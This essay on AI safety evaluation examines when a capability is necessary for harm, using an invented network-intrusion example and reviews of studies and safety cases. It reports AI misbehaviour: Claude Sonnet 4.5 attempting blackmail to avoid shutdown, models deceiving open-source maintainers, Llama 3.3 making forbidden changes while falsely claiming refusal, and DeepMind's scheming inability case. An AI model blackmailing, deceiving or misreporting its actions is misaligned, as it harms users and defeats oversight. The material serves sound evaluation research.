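As with the cut-off, the developer has to apply the same definition to its own new model. If it counts a helper's ability when explaining an exception, it also has to test the new model with a helper. Evaluators should collect the records of every agent and tool involved in a run, then repeat the run without the helper.

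### Blocking the capability

If success requires a capability, the system should fail when evaluators remove it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to written explanations in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They remove internal concepts that a model's reasoning shares with its direct answer and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They argue that a resemblance between the reasoning and the direct answer cannot establish that the concepts drive the answer.

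The best block depends on the capability.

| What evaluators block | What it means if success survives | Why a loss of success may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Success does not need written working, but the model may do the same work internally | Other parts of the task may need written working |
| A tool or second agent | Success does not need that helper | The helper may also do routine work |
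| Programs written by the system | Success does not need an exploit of the system's own | Harmless scripts may stop working too |
| An internal feature | Success does not need that feature, but others may do the same job | The block may damage unrelated abilities |

Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated office, where it learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Normally, the model said in 71% of runs that this was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. When the researchers suppressed directions in its activations associated with words such as "fake" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. If the suppression had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the suppressed half of the runs would be about 1 in 10,000. However, the runs came from only six prompts,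 so they are not fully independent.

Suppressing a capability can test whether it is necessary. When the model's awareness of being tested was suppressed, it still avoided blackmail in 167 of 180 runs. Awareness therefore seems not to be strictly necessary for avoiding blackmail in this scenario, although some may have survived the suppression. The 13 blackmail attempts suggest that awareness contributed to good behaviour in some runs.

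Blocking one capability can also damage others. In a broader experiment, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active directions found by the lens at each position in the text, across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification, but its scores for translation and summarizing fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. If an intrusion failed under this treatment, evaluators could not tell whether the system had lost its ability to plan or its ability to summarize what it had found. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations hard in one direction, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing.

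Evaluators therefore need a control task that requires similar work but not the blocked capability. A multiple-choice quiz would have been a poor control here because it would have missed most of the damage. Evaluators can also apply random changes of the same size to the activations to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

Blocking a capability in the model's activations may also fail to remove it completely. In the same experiment, Sonnet 4.5 coped better with maths problems when it could write out the steps, so a model can do some of the work in its written output instead of its activations. Evaluators who want to test whether success needs planning may have to block it in both places.

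A rare success may not recur in 100 reruns even without a block. If evaluators saved the run's state just before the decisive step, they can restart from there, where success may be much more likely.

### Why hidden use needs positive evidence

We would expect a transcript with no sign of the capability whether the system used the capability without showing it or succeeded another way. Such a transcript therefore neither refutes nor supports a developer's claim that the system must have used the capability somewhere in its activations. General findings that models omit influences from their written reasoning show that hidden use is possible in a particular run, but not that it occurred.

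Good evidence that the system used the capability without showing it would be a trace outside the transcript, repeated use of the skill on new problems, or failure at the task when the capability is blocked in a way that leaves performance on similar tasks intact. A single reading from activations is much weaker evidence, especially if nobody has tested the method on runs where the answer is known. Evaluators should also apply the method to failed runs by systems classed as lacking the capability. If it detects exploit writing just as often in those runs, its result doesn't help explain the exception.

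Proving hidden use also creates a problem for the developer. If one system wrote an exploit without the transcript or the capability test revealing it, the developer's own system may be able to do the same.

### An exploit missing from the transcript

In the invented example, the evaluators compare the network logs with the transcripts of the two remaining exceptions. In one run, the transcript shows the system sending a file to the inner machine, but the recording software saved only the file's name. The network log contains the whole file, which is a working exploit for an unfamiliar flaw. The system wrote it in a single step, without visible analysis or drafts.

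To find out whether the exploit caused the success, the evaluators restart the run from just before the system wrote the file. They run it 60 times without a block, 60 times without written reasoning, and 60 times with a filter that stops any program the system writes from reaching the machine. As a control, they give the system a password and ask it to reach a similar machine with standard tools.

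| Successes in 60 runs (invented example) | No block | No written reasoning | No programs of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, from the saved point | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Control task with a password | 51 | 14 | 49 |

Removing written reasoning cuts success at both intrusions and the control task by about three-quarters, so we learn little from this about exploit writing in particular. The filter hardly affects the control task. If it had reduced intrusions by the same proportion, about 23 would have remained, but there were none.

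The evaluators still have to explain why the suspect system solved none of the 120 retest problems. They find that none involved this kind of flaw. They write 40 new problems that do, each with a flaw the systems cannot have seen before, and give them to all 12 systems under the retest conditions. The suspect system solves 26 (65%), above the original 50% cut-off. The eight systems already classed as able also pass, and the other three solve none. The suspect system had seldom used the ability during the intrusion runs because it reached the machine with that flaw only twice in 100 attempts.

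The evaluators reclassify the system and all 100 of its runs. They also have to include this kind of flaw when they test whether any new system lacks the capability.

| Invented example after the check for hidden use | Capability present (9 systems) | Capability absent, on the evaluators' record (3 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds | 197 | 1 |
| Run fails | 703 | 298 |
| All runs | 900 | 299 |

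Consistency rises from 0.990 to 0.995, and the success rate without the capability falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. The upper end of that rate's 95% confidence interval stays at about 1.8%, because there are now fewer runs by systems without the capability.

In the other exception, the network log contains no exploit. When the evaluators restart that run from a saved point, the system gets in 9 times out of 60 without the filter and 8 times out of 60 with it.

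## When the exception stands: other routes to the same harm and how to revise the claim

One exception remains in the invented example. The system searched the first machine it had entered, found a password in an ordinary file and used it to log in to the inner machine without writing an exploit. The password came from the typical office files that the builders of the test network had put there, not from anyone's solution notes, and careless administrators leave passwords in such files outside tests too. The evaluators therefore accept the run as a substitute route, so intrusion does not strictly require exploit writing. They still have to find out how much the route matters and decide what to claim instead.

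### Necessity on a graph of steps

Before this run, the evaluators had assumed that there was only one path to the inner machine. Now they know of two:

- start → map the network → write an exploit → inner machine
- start → map the network → find a password → inner machine

A capability is necessary for a harm only if every path from the start to the harm includes a step that needs it. Exploit writing met that condition when the graph had one path, but the new path doesn't need it, so it is no longer necessary, even if systems rarely take that path. Both paths include mapping the network, so that capability may still be necessary. Adding a path can remove capabilities from the list of necessary ones but can't add any, so a graph with missing paths can make too many capabilities look necessary.

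Safety engineers draw similar structures called fault trees, which show how failures combine to cause an accident, and security analysts use attack trees, which show how an attacker's steps combine to reach a goal. In a fault tree, a minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just enough to cause the accident, which corresponds to a complete route in an attack tree. Graph theorists instead use "cut" to mean a set of steps whose removal blocks every route. The table lists both kinds of set for the invented example.

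| Invented example | One known path | Two known paths |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sets of steps that are enough for intrusion | {map, exploit} | {map, exploit} and {map, password} |
| Smallest sets of steps whose removal blocks intrusion | {map} and {exploit} | {map} and {exploit, password} |

A capability is strictly necessary for intrusion if every set of capabilities that is enough for intrusion includes it or, equivalently, if removing it alone blocks intrusion. When a system can intrude either by writing exploits or by finding passwords, ruling out intrusion requires removing both capabilities.

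Researchers who use qualitative comparative analysis would now call exploit writing an INUS condition, because it is necessary for one route to the harm but other routes also suffice. Schneider and Rohlfing illustrate this kind of situation, called equifinality, with a study of constitutional control over governments in 43 parliamentary democracies. The study found two combinations of conditions that were each roughly sufficient for strong control. Both included the absence of a semi-presidential system, but that alone does not show that the absence is necessary.

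Tested separately, however, it had a consistency of only 0.86. Eight countries had strong control but fitted neither combination, and seven of them are classed as semi-presidential in the data. A step shared by the known routes looked necessary because the list of routes was incomplete. Mapping the network could also turn out to be unnecessary if some system reaches the inner machine by luck, without knowing the layout.

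### Reproducing the route and learning what it takes

The evaluators had already restarted the exceptional run 120 times from a saved point, just after the system opened the folder that held the password. The system got in 17 times (14%), counting restarts both with and without the filter on its own programs. The evaluators now delete the password and restart the run another 60 times, and the system never gets in. The successes therefore depended on the password, since the chance of 60 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 10,000 if deleting it had made no difference.

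How often the route works in complete runs is harder to estimate. One success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%. The evaluators can get a second estimate by splitting the route into two steps. The system opened the folder in 6 of its 100 runs, and 14% of the restarts from there succeeded, so the route should work in about 0.85% of complete runs. But all the restarts began from the same saved state, which may have been unusually favourable.

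Systems that can write exploits may also take an easier route. The evaluators search the 197 conforming successes and find 12 in which the system could write exploits but logged in with the same password instead. These runs still count as conforming because the systems passed the separate capability test, but they contradict the claim that every successful run uses an exploit. The password route accounts for 13 of the 198 successes, although the table of exceptions lists only one.

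The evaluators give the system increasing amounts of help to learn which part of the route is difficult. When they tell it that the folder contains a login, it gets in on 36 of 60 restarts from the saved point. When they also give it the password and name the machine, it gets in 52 times. Logging in is easy for this system, but it usually fails to notice that text in an ordinary file can be used to log in to another machine.

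Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system that helps name such a skill. The system divides an attack scenario into steps and rates how hard each would be for a person. It treats exploit development separately from intelligence gathering, which includes finding stored credentials. In its worked example, a ten-step scenario based on publicly reported methods of a Russian espionage group, the hardest step is moving to a second machine with stolen credentials. That step scores only 3.4, and Irregular counts anything below 4 as easy.

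A SOLVE+ score for a whole scenario is always at least as high as the score of its hardest step. This is reasonable for a route with fixed steps. But if another route avoids the hardest step, the harm may be easier to cause than the score suggests.

### How fixed milestones miss other routes

Multiplying the success rates of successive steps, as the evaluators did with the folder, is a known way to estimate rare successes. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it for dangerous-capability evaluations in 2024. They divided a task into milestones, started the agent at each one as if it had completed those before, and multiplied the results:

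P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Testing each milestone separately takes fewer runs than testing the whole task. If a task has three milestones and an agent passes each 10% of the time, it completes the task on average once in 1,000 runs, so 100 complete runs have a 90% chance of producing no successes. If evaluators instead run each milestone 100 times, they should see about ten successes at each.

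Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared such estimates with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo for some easier ones. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for one task. When they graded only the final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

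The method underestimates because it assumes that an agent can solve the task only by completing every milestone in the given order. Successful runs that skip a milestone or complete the milestones in another order count towards the true success rate but not towards the estimate. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method. They expect a larger error on complex tasks such as debugging a large program, where an agent could reasonably start with any of several bugs.

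If a system never passes a milestone, the whole product is zero. If the evaluators in the invented example had made exploit writing a milestone, they would have estimated a zero success rate for the three systems that cannot write exploits, without giving those systems a chance to use the password. The method assumes that exploit writing is necessary, so evaluators cannot use it to test that assumption.

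Later work keeps this assumption but states it openly. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what a record of nothing but failures at each milestone shows about a campaign of many attempts. Suppose that a task has k steps, that an agent makes B attempts at single steps, and that it passes one particular step with probability at most p, whatever happened before. It follows from their results that

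P(the agent completes the task) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p

This is the inability argument in mathematical form. Poor performance at one step limits the risk of the whole attack, even if the agent performs every other step perfectly. But the model's first condition is that no step can be skipped and no alternative route exists.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the model to one of Phuong's tasks, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. Under the model's assumptions, if every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of any success in 166 complete trials is at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They acknowledge that an agent might complete the task without going through these milestones. Another route that worked once in 1,000 trials would by itself give a 15% chance of at least one success in 166 trials.

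Evaluators can reduce this problem by letting agents choose their own way to the goal, because only such tests can reveal a route that avoids the capability thought necessary. Irregular builds the scenarios in *CyScenarioBench*, its private set of simulated attacks, from attack trees and marks each node with the capabilities it requires. Some tests follow a single branch of a tree, while others simulate a whole campaign with several possible paths. Irregular describes the campaign tests as much harder to design.

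### Unplanned routes in AI evaluations

Agents often succeed without the expected method when evaluators leave the choice to them. *NatureBench* (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 90 scientific tasks taken from published papers and compared their methods with those in the papers. Agents that used the same broad family of methods as the paper matched the best published result in 37.7% of runs, and those that used a different family did so in 29.6%. The published method may have helped, but nearly a third of the hundreds of runs that used a different family would have contradicted a claim that it was necessary for matching the result.

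These were harmless scientific tasks, and their method families are very broad. The ExploitGym runs mentioned earlier provide similar evidence from cybersecurity, since an agent captured the flag without using the assigned flaw.

Agents may also look for routes outside the simulated network. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs. According to CyberScoop, two of the models took 19 malicious actions in 10 of these runs, including attempts to tamper with a real open-source project and deceive its maintainers. AISI stressed that the models had not escaped from a sealed test environment. The figures count actions, not successful intrusions, so they can't be used to work out how often such routes succeed. But a route through people depends on persuasion, which a test of exploit writing does not measure.

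Gekker and colleagues recommend that evaluators map every output that would pass a test, to make sure no approach is easier than the intended one. This is feasible for a short task with a fixed answer. But nobody can list every route through a simulated network with thousands of files and several machines, and the map will probably grow each time a new model finds another. A necessity claim based on such a map should therefore include a date and a list of the systems evaluators used to look for gaps.

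### Four ways to revise the claim

The simplest revision is to drop the claim. A researcher loses little, because exploit writing still predicts success very well. In the corrected table, systems with this capability succeed in 22% of runs, compared with 0.3% for systems without it. But a developer loses the first premise of the inability argument and needs another reason to consider the system safe.

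Evaluators can also narrow the claim to networks that contain no stray passwords. The narrower claim is useful only if someone can check that condition before an attack. A company could search its own network for stray passwords, remove them and then rely on the claim. A developer who releases a model to the public cannot do this for everyone else's network. Restricting the claim to "networks that can only be entered with an exploit" would not help, because that condition repeats the claim.

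A third option is to claim that intrusion requires either exploit writing or the use of found passwords. Vis and Dul call this a necessary OR-configuration and credit Damien Bol and Francesca Luppi (2013) with a systematic procedure for finding such combinations. Each part is what James Mahoney, Erin Kimball and Kendra Koivu (2009) called a SUIN condition, short for a sufficient but unnecessary part of a factor that is insufficient but necessary. Here the factor is "exploit or password", and either part is sufficient to satisfy it, so neither is necessary. The factor is necessary for intrusion if there is no third route, but not sufficient, because the system also has to map the network.

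The parts of an OR-configuration are the steps that someone would have to block together, which is why {exploit, password} appeared as a blocking set once the graph had two paths.

The fourth option is to replace both capabilities with a broader one, such as the ability to spot and use weaknesses in a network, whether in the software or in people's habits. Vis and Dul's example of an apple pie helps show when this is reasonable. A pie needs a green apple or a red apple, and "apple" covers both. A chemical with an apple scent might also make a pie taste of apple, but no natural category contains both the fruit and the chemical. Vis and Dul think either kind of combination can be useful for theory or policy advice.

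It was reasonable to treat the unfamiliar kind of software flaw found in the previous check as part of exploit writing, because it and the familiar kind are varieties of the same thing. Attacking passwords has the same effect as writing exploits, but a system may be good at one and hopeless at the other. If evaluators test the broader ability with a mixture of problems and use the average score, a system that is excellent with passwords but cannot write exploits might fail, and its next success would then look like an exception to the new claim. Evaluators should therefore score each kind of weakness separately and count a system as lacking the broad ability only if it fails them all.

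Vis and Dul nevertheless consider single necessary conditions more meaningful than alternatives joined by "or", because only a single condition is a true prerequisite. A developer needs one convincing test of inability for a single necessary capability, but one for every alternative in an OR-configuration.

### How revised claims become trivial

Adding an alternative to a necessity claim cannot lower its consistency. A success fits the claim if any of the listed capabilities was present, so evaluators can reach perfect consistency by adding the route behind each exception as it appears. In the invented example, "exploit or password" has a consistency of 198/198, but only because the evaluators added "password" to fit the one success that "exploit" did not cover.

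Vis and Dul also warn against including redundant alternatives in an OR-configuration, because if a condition is already necessary, "that condition or anything else" is necessary too. Evaluators can check for redundancy by removing one alternative at a time. If every success still has at least one of the remaining alternatives, the removed one is redundant.

Each alternative added to the claim also reduces the number of systems that could contradict it. If each capability on the list were present in 75% of systems, independently of the others, 25% of systems would lack a given capability, about 6% would lack both of a given pair, and under 2% would lack all of a given three. An evaluation of twelve systems would probably include none that lacked all three, so the claim, even if true, would be close to trivial.

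A broad capability can also become trivial if it only restates the harmful task. For example, any system that breaks into another machine has "the ability to get into other machines" by definition. Evaluators can avoid this by writing a test for the broad capability that does not include the harmful task, then checking that some systems fail it.

### Testing the revision on new runs

When evaluators revise a claim because of an exception, that exception cannot also count as evidence for the revised claim. They therefore have to write down the new claim, say which results would contradict it, and test it on new runs.

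In the invented example, the three systems that cannot write exploits are K, L and M, and K produced the exception. The evaluators first test separately whether each system can find and use stored passwords. K and L pass, but M solves none of the problems. The evaluators then build new networks, half with a stray password and half without, and run each system 200 times on each kind.

| System (invented example) | Passes the password test | Successes, networks with a stray password | Successes, networks without one |
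|---|---|---|---|
| K | yes | 7 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| L | yes | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| M | no | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

All nine successes used a found password. If stray passwords made no difference, the chance that all nine successes would occur in the networks that had them would be 1 in 512. The overall success rate in those networks was 1.5%, but K's was 3.5%, so the 0.85% estimate from the original network would have understated K's ability elsewhere.

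The second table applies the results to the four revisions.

| Revision | What would contradict it | Result of the new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the claim | nothing, since no claim remains | a developer can still report the measured success rates |
| Narrow it to networks without stray passwords | a success there by K, L or M | none in 600 runs, so the average rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence |
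| "Exploit writing or use of found passwords" | a success by M | none in 400 runs, so M's rate is below 0.75% with 95% confidence |
| A broader ability to spot and use weaknesses | a success by a system that fails every part of the broader test | only M could fail every part, so the evidence is the same 400 runs |

The narrower claim has the best support, because three systems could have contradicted it and none did. It is the one to use for networks whose owners have checked for stray passwords. The "or" claim depends entirely on M. Eleven of the twelve systems have at least one of the two capabilities, so a high consistency would be weak evidence. The "or" claim is still useful for testing, because it gives developers a reason to check new systems for both capabilities. But many systems that cannot write exploits can probably read files and notice a password, so few will qualify as safe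 on this argument.

Nine successes by the same route are also weak evidence that no other route exists. If 28% of the successes by systems without exploit writing came from a third route, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none among nine. The evaluators should keep running K, L and M on networks of different designs and examine every success. If M ever gets in, they should drop the claim rather than add a third alternative to it, because all twelve systems would then have at least one of the listed capabilities and none could contradict the claim.

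## Using the claim for a safety decision when attackers choose the path

One exception among 198 successes barely weakens an explanation. A researcher can still say that AI systems nearly always break into the test network by writing exploits, and describe the password route as a rare alternative. But a developer deciding whether to release system K, which found the password, has to consider attackers who will look for that alternative on purpose. They can try as many times as their resources allow, keep whatever works and share it. This process, called adversarial selection, can make the rarest route in a test the usual route in real attacks.

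### The tally after review

The checks removed five of the six exceptions in the invented example.

| Invented example | Exceptions | Runs without the capability | Success rate without it | Upper bound on that rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 6 | 500 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.970 |
| Grader error corrected | 5 | 500 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.975 |
| Leaked run discarded | 4 | 499 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.980 |
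| Misclassified system moved | 2 | 399 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.990 |
| Hidden exploit found | 1 | 299 | 0.33% | 1.6% | 0.995 |

The upper bound is one-sided. If the true rate were above it, the chance of seeing so few successes would be less than 5%.

If eight of the 197 conforming successes by the nine able systems also turned out to be false, consistency would be 189/190, which still rounds to 0.995, so a developer can learn almost nothing about the remaining risk from this figure. The success rate without the capability fell by almost three-quarters during the review, but its upper bound fell by only a third, because each reclassification also removed 100 runs.

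### How repetition changes a small rate

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to the observed rate, its upper bound, and K's rate on the new networks that contained a stray password.

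| Attempts (invented example) | Observed rate, 0.33% | Upper bound, 1.6% | K where there is a stray password, 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3% | 15% | 30% |
| 100 | 28% | 80% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repetition can also make up for a missing skill. The nine systems that can write exploits get in on 22% of their runs. At the observed rate, an attacker using a system that can't write exploits needs 74 attempts to have the same 22% chance of getting in at least once. That may be only a small obstacle if each attempt takes few resources and nobody is counting them.

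Evaluators who made only 100 runs would miss a route this rare 72% of the time, while an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly find it.

Sharing methods matters as much as persistence. Suppose 50 people each make 20 attempts. Each has about a 6% chance of getting in, but there is a 96% chance that at least one does, and that person can tell the others how. The password won't work on another network, but the others can still use the idea of searching office files for logins. A hint of that kind roughly quadrupled K's success rate in the restarts.

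### When the attempts are not independent

The formula can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose one network in ten has a stray password, and that K gets into those networks 3.3% of the time and never gets into the others. Its average rate is 0.33%, as before. But 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen network have at most a 10% chance of producing a success, because nine networks in ten have no password to find. If the success rate varies between targets and the attacker learns nothing from failure, the formula overstates the risk to a randomly chosen target. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can try 1,000 different networks once each, and then the 96% applies again.

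Learning has the opposite effect. A person who reads the failed transcripts can choose the best system, pick promising targets and improve the instructions, so p rises from one attempt to the next. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's own testers, and proposes giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. An evaluator can do the same with a known exception by describing the route to the system and measuring how often it then succeeds. That rate is a better estimate of a determined attacker's chance of success than the 0.33%.

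### What a clean record would have shown

It is tempting to think that the developer would be safe if K had never found the password. Solving the earlier formula for sample sizes gives the 95% upper bound after n runs without a success:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 299 runs this is 1.0%, which allows a 63% chance of success over 100 attempts. Counting the one exception raises that figure to 80%. The exception refutes strict necessity, but most of the uncertainty about the rate comes from having so few runs. The narrower claim about networks without stray passwords has the same weakness, since its 600 clean runs are compatible with a 39% chance of a break-in over 100 attempts.

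By the same rule, evaluators need about 3k/R runs without a success to show with 95% confidence that an attacker with k independent attempts has at most a chance R of succeeding. For a 1% chance over 1,000 attempts, that is about 300,000 runs.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often a short test misses damage. He gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems and compared the database before and after each of 2,128 runs. He counted as damage any irreversible change outside what the task allowed. In one task, the agent had to stop until an advisory board approved a change.

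No combination of model and task produced damage every time. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task and in no other task, so a single run of that task would have missed the problem 84% of the time. An auditor would need 18 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to under 5%. Across the 13 damaging combinations in Khurdi's development data, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time. In a separate set of models that he had kept back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but this rests on only five combinations, fewer than the eight he had said in advance he would need. He also designed the tasks so that damage would be frequent without being certain, so his results don't show how common such damage is in ordinary use.

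A clean record may be inaccurate. In 12 of its 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. A grader who read only the declarations would have recorded those 12 runs as safe refusals.

### Why three systems are weaker evidence than 299 runs

The upper bound of 1.6% treats the 299 runs as independent draws from one kind of system. In fact they come from K, L and M, which differ in how well they find and use passwords. If the developer wants to release K, the relevant evidence is K's own runs. If the claim covers any system that can't write exploits, there are only three examples of such a system. Had none of the three ever got in, up to 63% of all such systems might still have been able to, at 95% confidence. (For samples this small, the 3/n rule breaks down and the exact formula is necessary. Khurdi gives the case of none in five,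 where the exact bound is 45% and the rule gives 60%.)

Statisticians describe this clustering with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the variation that lies between groups. If each group has m runs, a total of n runs carries about as much information about other groups as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Khurdi estimates ρ at 0.21 for damage across 100 combinations of model and task. With that value, the 299 invented runs would be worth about 14 independent ones. If ρ were only 0.02, they would be worth about 100. Nobody can estimate ρ well from three systems, so a developer who wants to make a general claim needs more systems, and adding runs of the same three will not help much.

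### Forecasting what is too rare to see

Since nobody can run a test as large as deployment, researchers have tried to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that the same query can draw a harmful answer on one occasion and a refusal on the next. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

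1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which is the earlier formula without the assumption that every attempt has the same chance. The total can be high even when every single probability is low.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test may not include them. The method estimates how bad they will be:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
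2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the size of the deployment.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

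This is useful for finding out which behaviours need attention, but a factor of ten matters a lot in a release decision. Over 100 attempts, it is the difference between a 28% and a 97% chance of a break-in. The method also takes a lot of time and computation when evaluators have to estimate each probability by repetition. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. An intrusion run takes far longer than answering a question, and K's success rate on most networks would be too low to measure in 100 runs.

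More seriously, they say that their forecasts assume the queries in deployment are of the same kind as those in the test, and that they didn't study attackers who adapt. Attackers deliberately supply unusual inputs, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven language models in the study.

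Another approach needs fewer samples per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples harmful answers from that version and weights them to correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it counts as one-thousandth of an occurrence. Evaluators can estimate very small probabilities this way, but only for the queries they thought of.

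The probability also depends on who chooses the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that finds prompts which make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimates how often this would happen under a reference set of prompts. A developer needs this estimate to plan for ordinary use, but an attacker who has found one of those prompts can send it every time, however rarely other users would type it.

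### An inability argument about scheming

The best-known published argument of this kind concerns scheming. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes it, the argument has two parts:

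1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The first part names two necessary capabilities, so a single exception might not defeat the whole argument. Suppose a model with situational awareness but poor stealth caused severe harm through scheming in a realistic test. This would show that stealth isn't necessary, but situational awareness might still be, in which case the argument would work for any model that lacked it. The developer would then depend entirely on the tests of situational awareness. If the model in the exception lacked both capabilities, the first part would fail completely.

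Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness are variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it must change a configuration file. The reviewers consider the results only weak evidence that the model lacks the situational awareness that would matter in use. They also consider the five stealth tests only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth that would matter.

They also looked for exceptions in history. Two software failures caused large losses without requiring any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

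These cases count against one of the supporting claims in DeepMind's argument, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They are not deviant successes for the main claim, because both were accidents and the main claim concerns deliberate, covert action. Whether they count against the supporting claim also depends on the threshold for severe harm. The reviewers set it at $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties, which Knight Capital doesn't meet. Shah and colleagues reserve the term for incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and a defender of the argument could say that neither case qualifies. I doubt that dispute would end until the developer defines severe harm, which the reviewers say it has not done in the safety case.

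DeepMind itself objected that an AI agent may have many more opportunities to do harm than a human employee, so it may need less stealth on each occasion. A success rate of one unnoticed act of sabotage in 300 attempts would be far too low for a human spy, but a model may make 300 attempts in an afternoon.

A developer can avoid some of these disputes by testing for the harm itself. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* separates the claim that a system cannot scheme from the claim that it cannot cause the harm. The second claim doesn't assume anything about which capabilities the harm requires, so only an ordinary success can refute it, not a deviant one.

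### The same argument in a customer's hands

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone else tries to rely on DeepMind's argument. Its example is RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its product code. RobotCorp considers harms far smaller than a billion-dollar disaster unacceptable. Its limit is a loss of $10 million, a single death or more than one injury, and it wants the probability of exceeding that limit over three months to be below 1 in 10,000. It allots a quarter of that probability, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming.

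Eleven of their 18 objections to the resulting safety case concern the inability argument. Some of these are about the evidence. For example, the model did better than the human comparison group on two of the five stealth tasks, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Others are about necessity. An agent might try one configuration after another until something works, without understanding its situation at all. Repetition would then replace the capability assumed to be necessary.

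Barrett and colleagues also ask whether the necessity claim might be a "felicitous falsehood", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for a simplification that is true enough for its purpose. This is a useful way to judge "almost always necessary" claims. The assumption that exploit writing is necessary may be true enough for deciding what to test first but not for a release decision. In RobotCorp's case, Barrett and colleagues reject the assumption that every harm from scheming needs both stealth and situational awareness, because it leaves out harm that does not depend on stealth.

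They also argue that DeepMind's case relies on a safeguard as well as on the model's inability. It assumes that people at the company watch the model closely enough to stop anything less than expert stealth, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get those overseers.

One deviant success would therefore weaken RobotCorp's safety case much less than DeepMind's. RobotCorp also plans to check the agent's code and build physical limits into the robots, and those protections would remain. Barrett and colleagues expect to delete the inability argument from any later version. They think such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and cite the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face.

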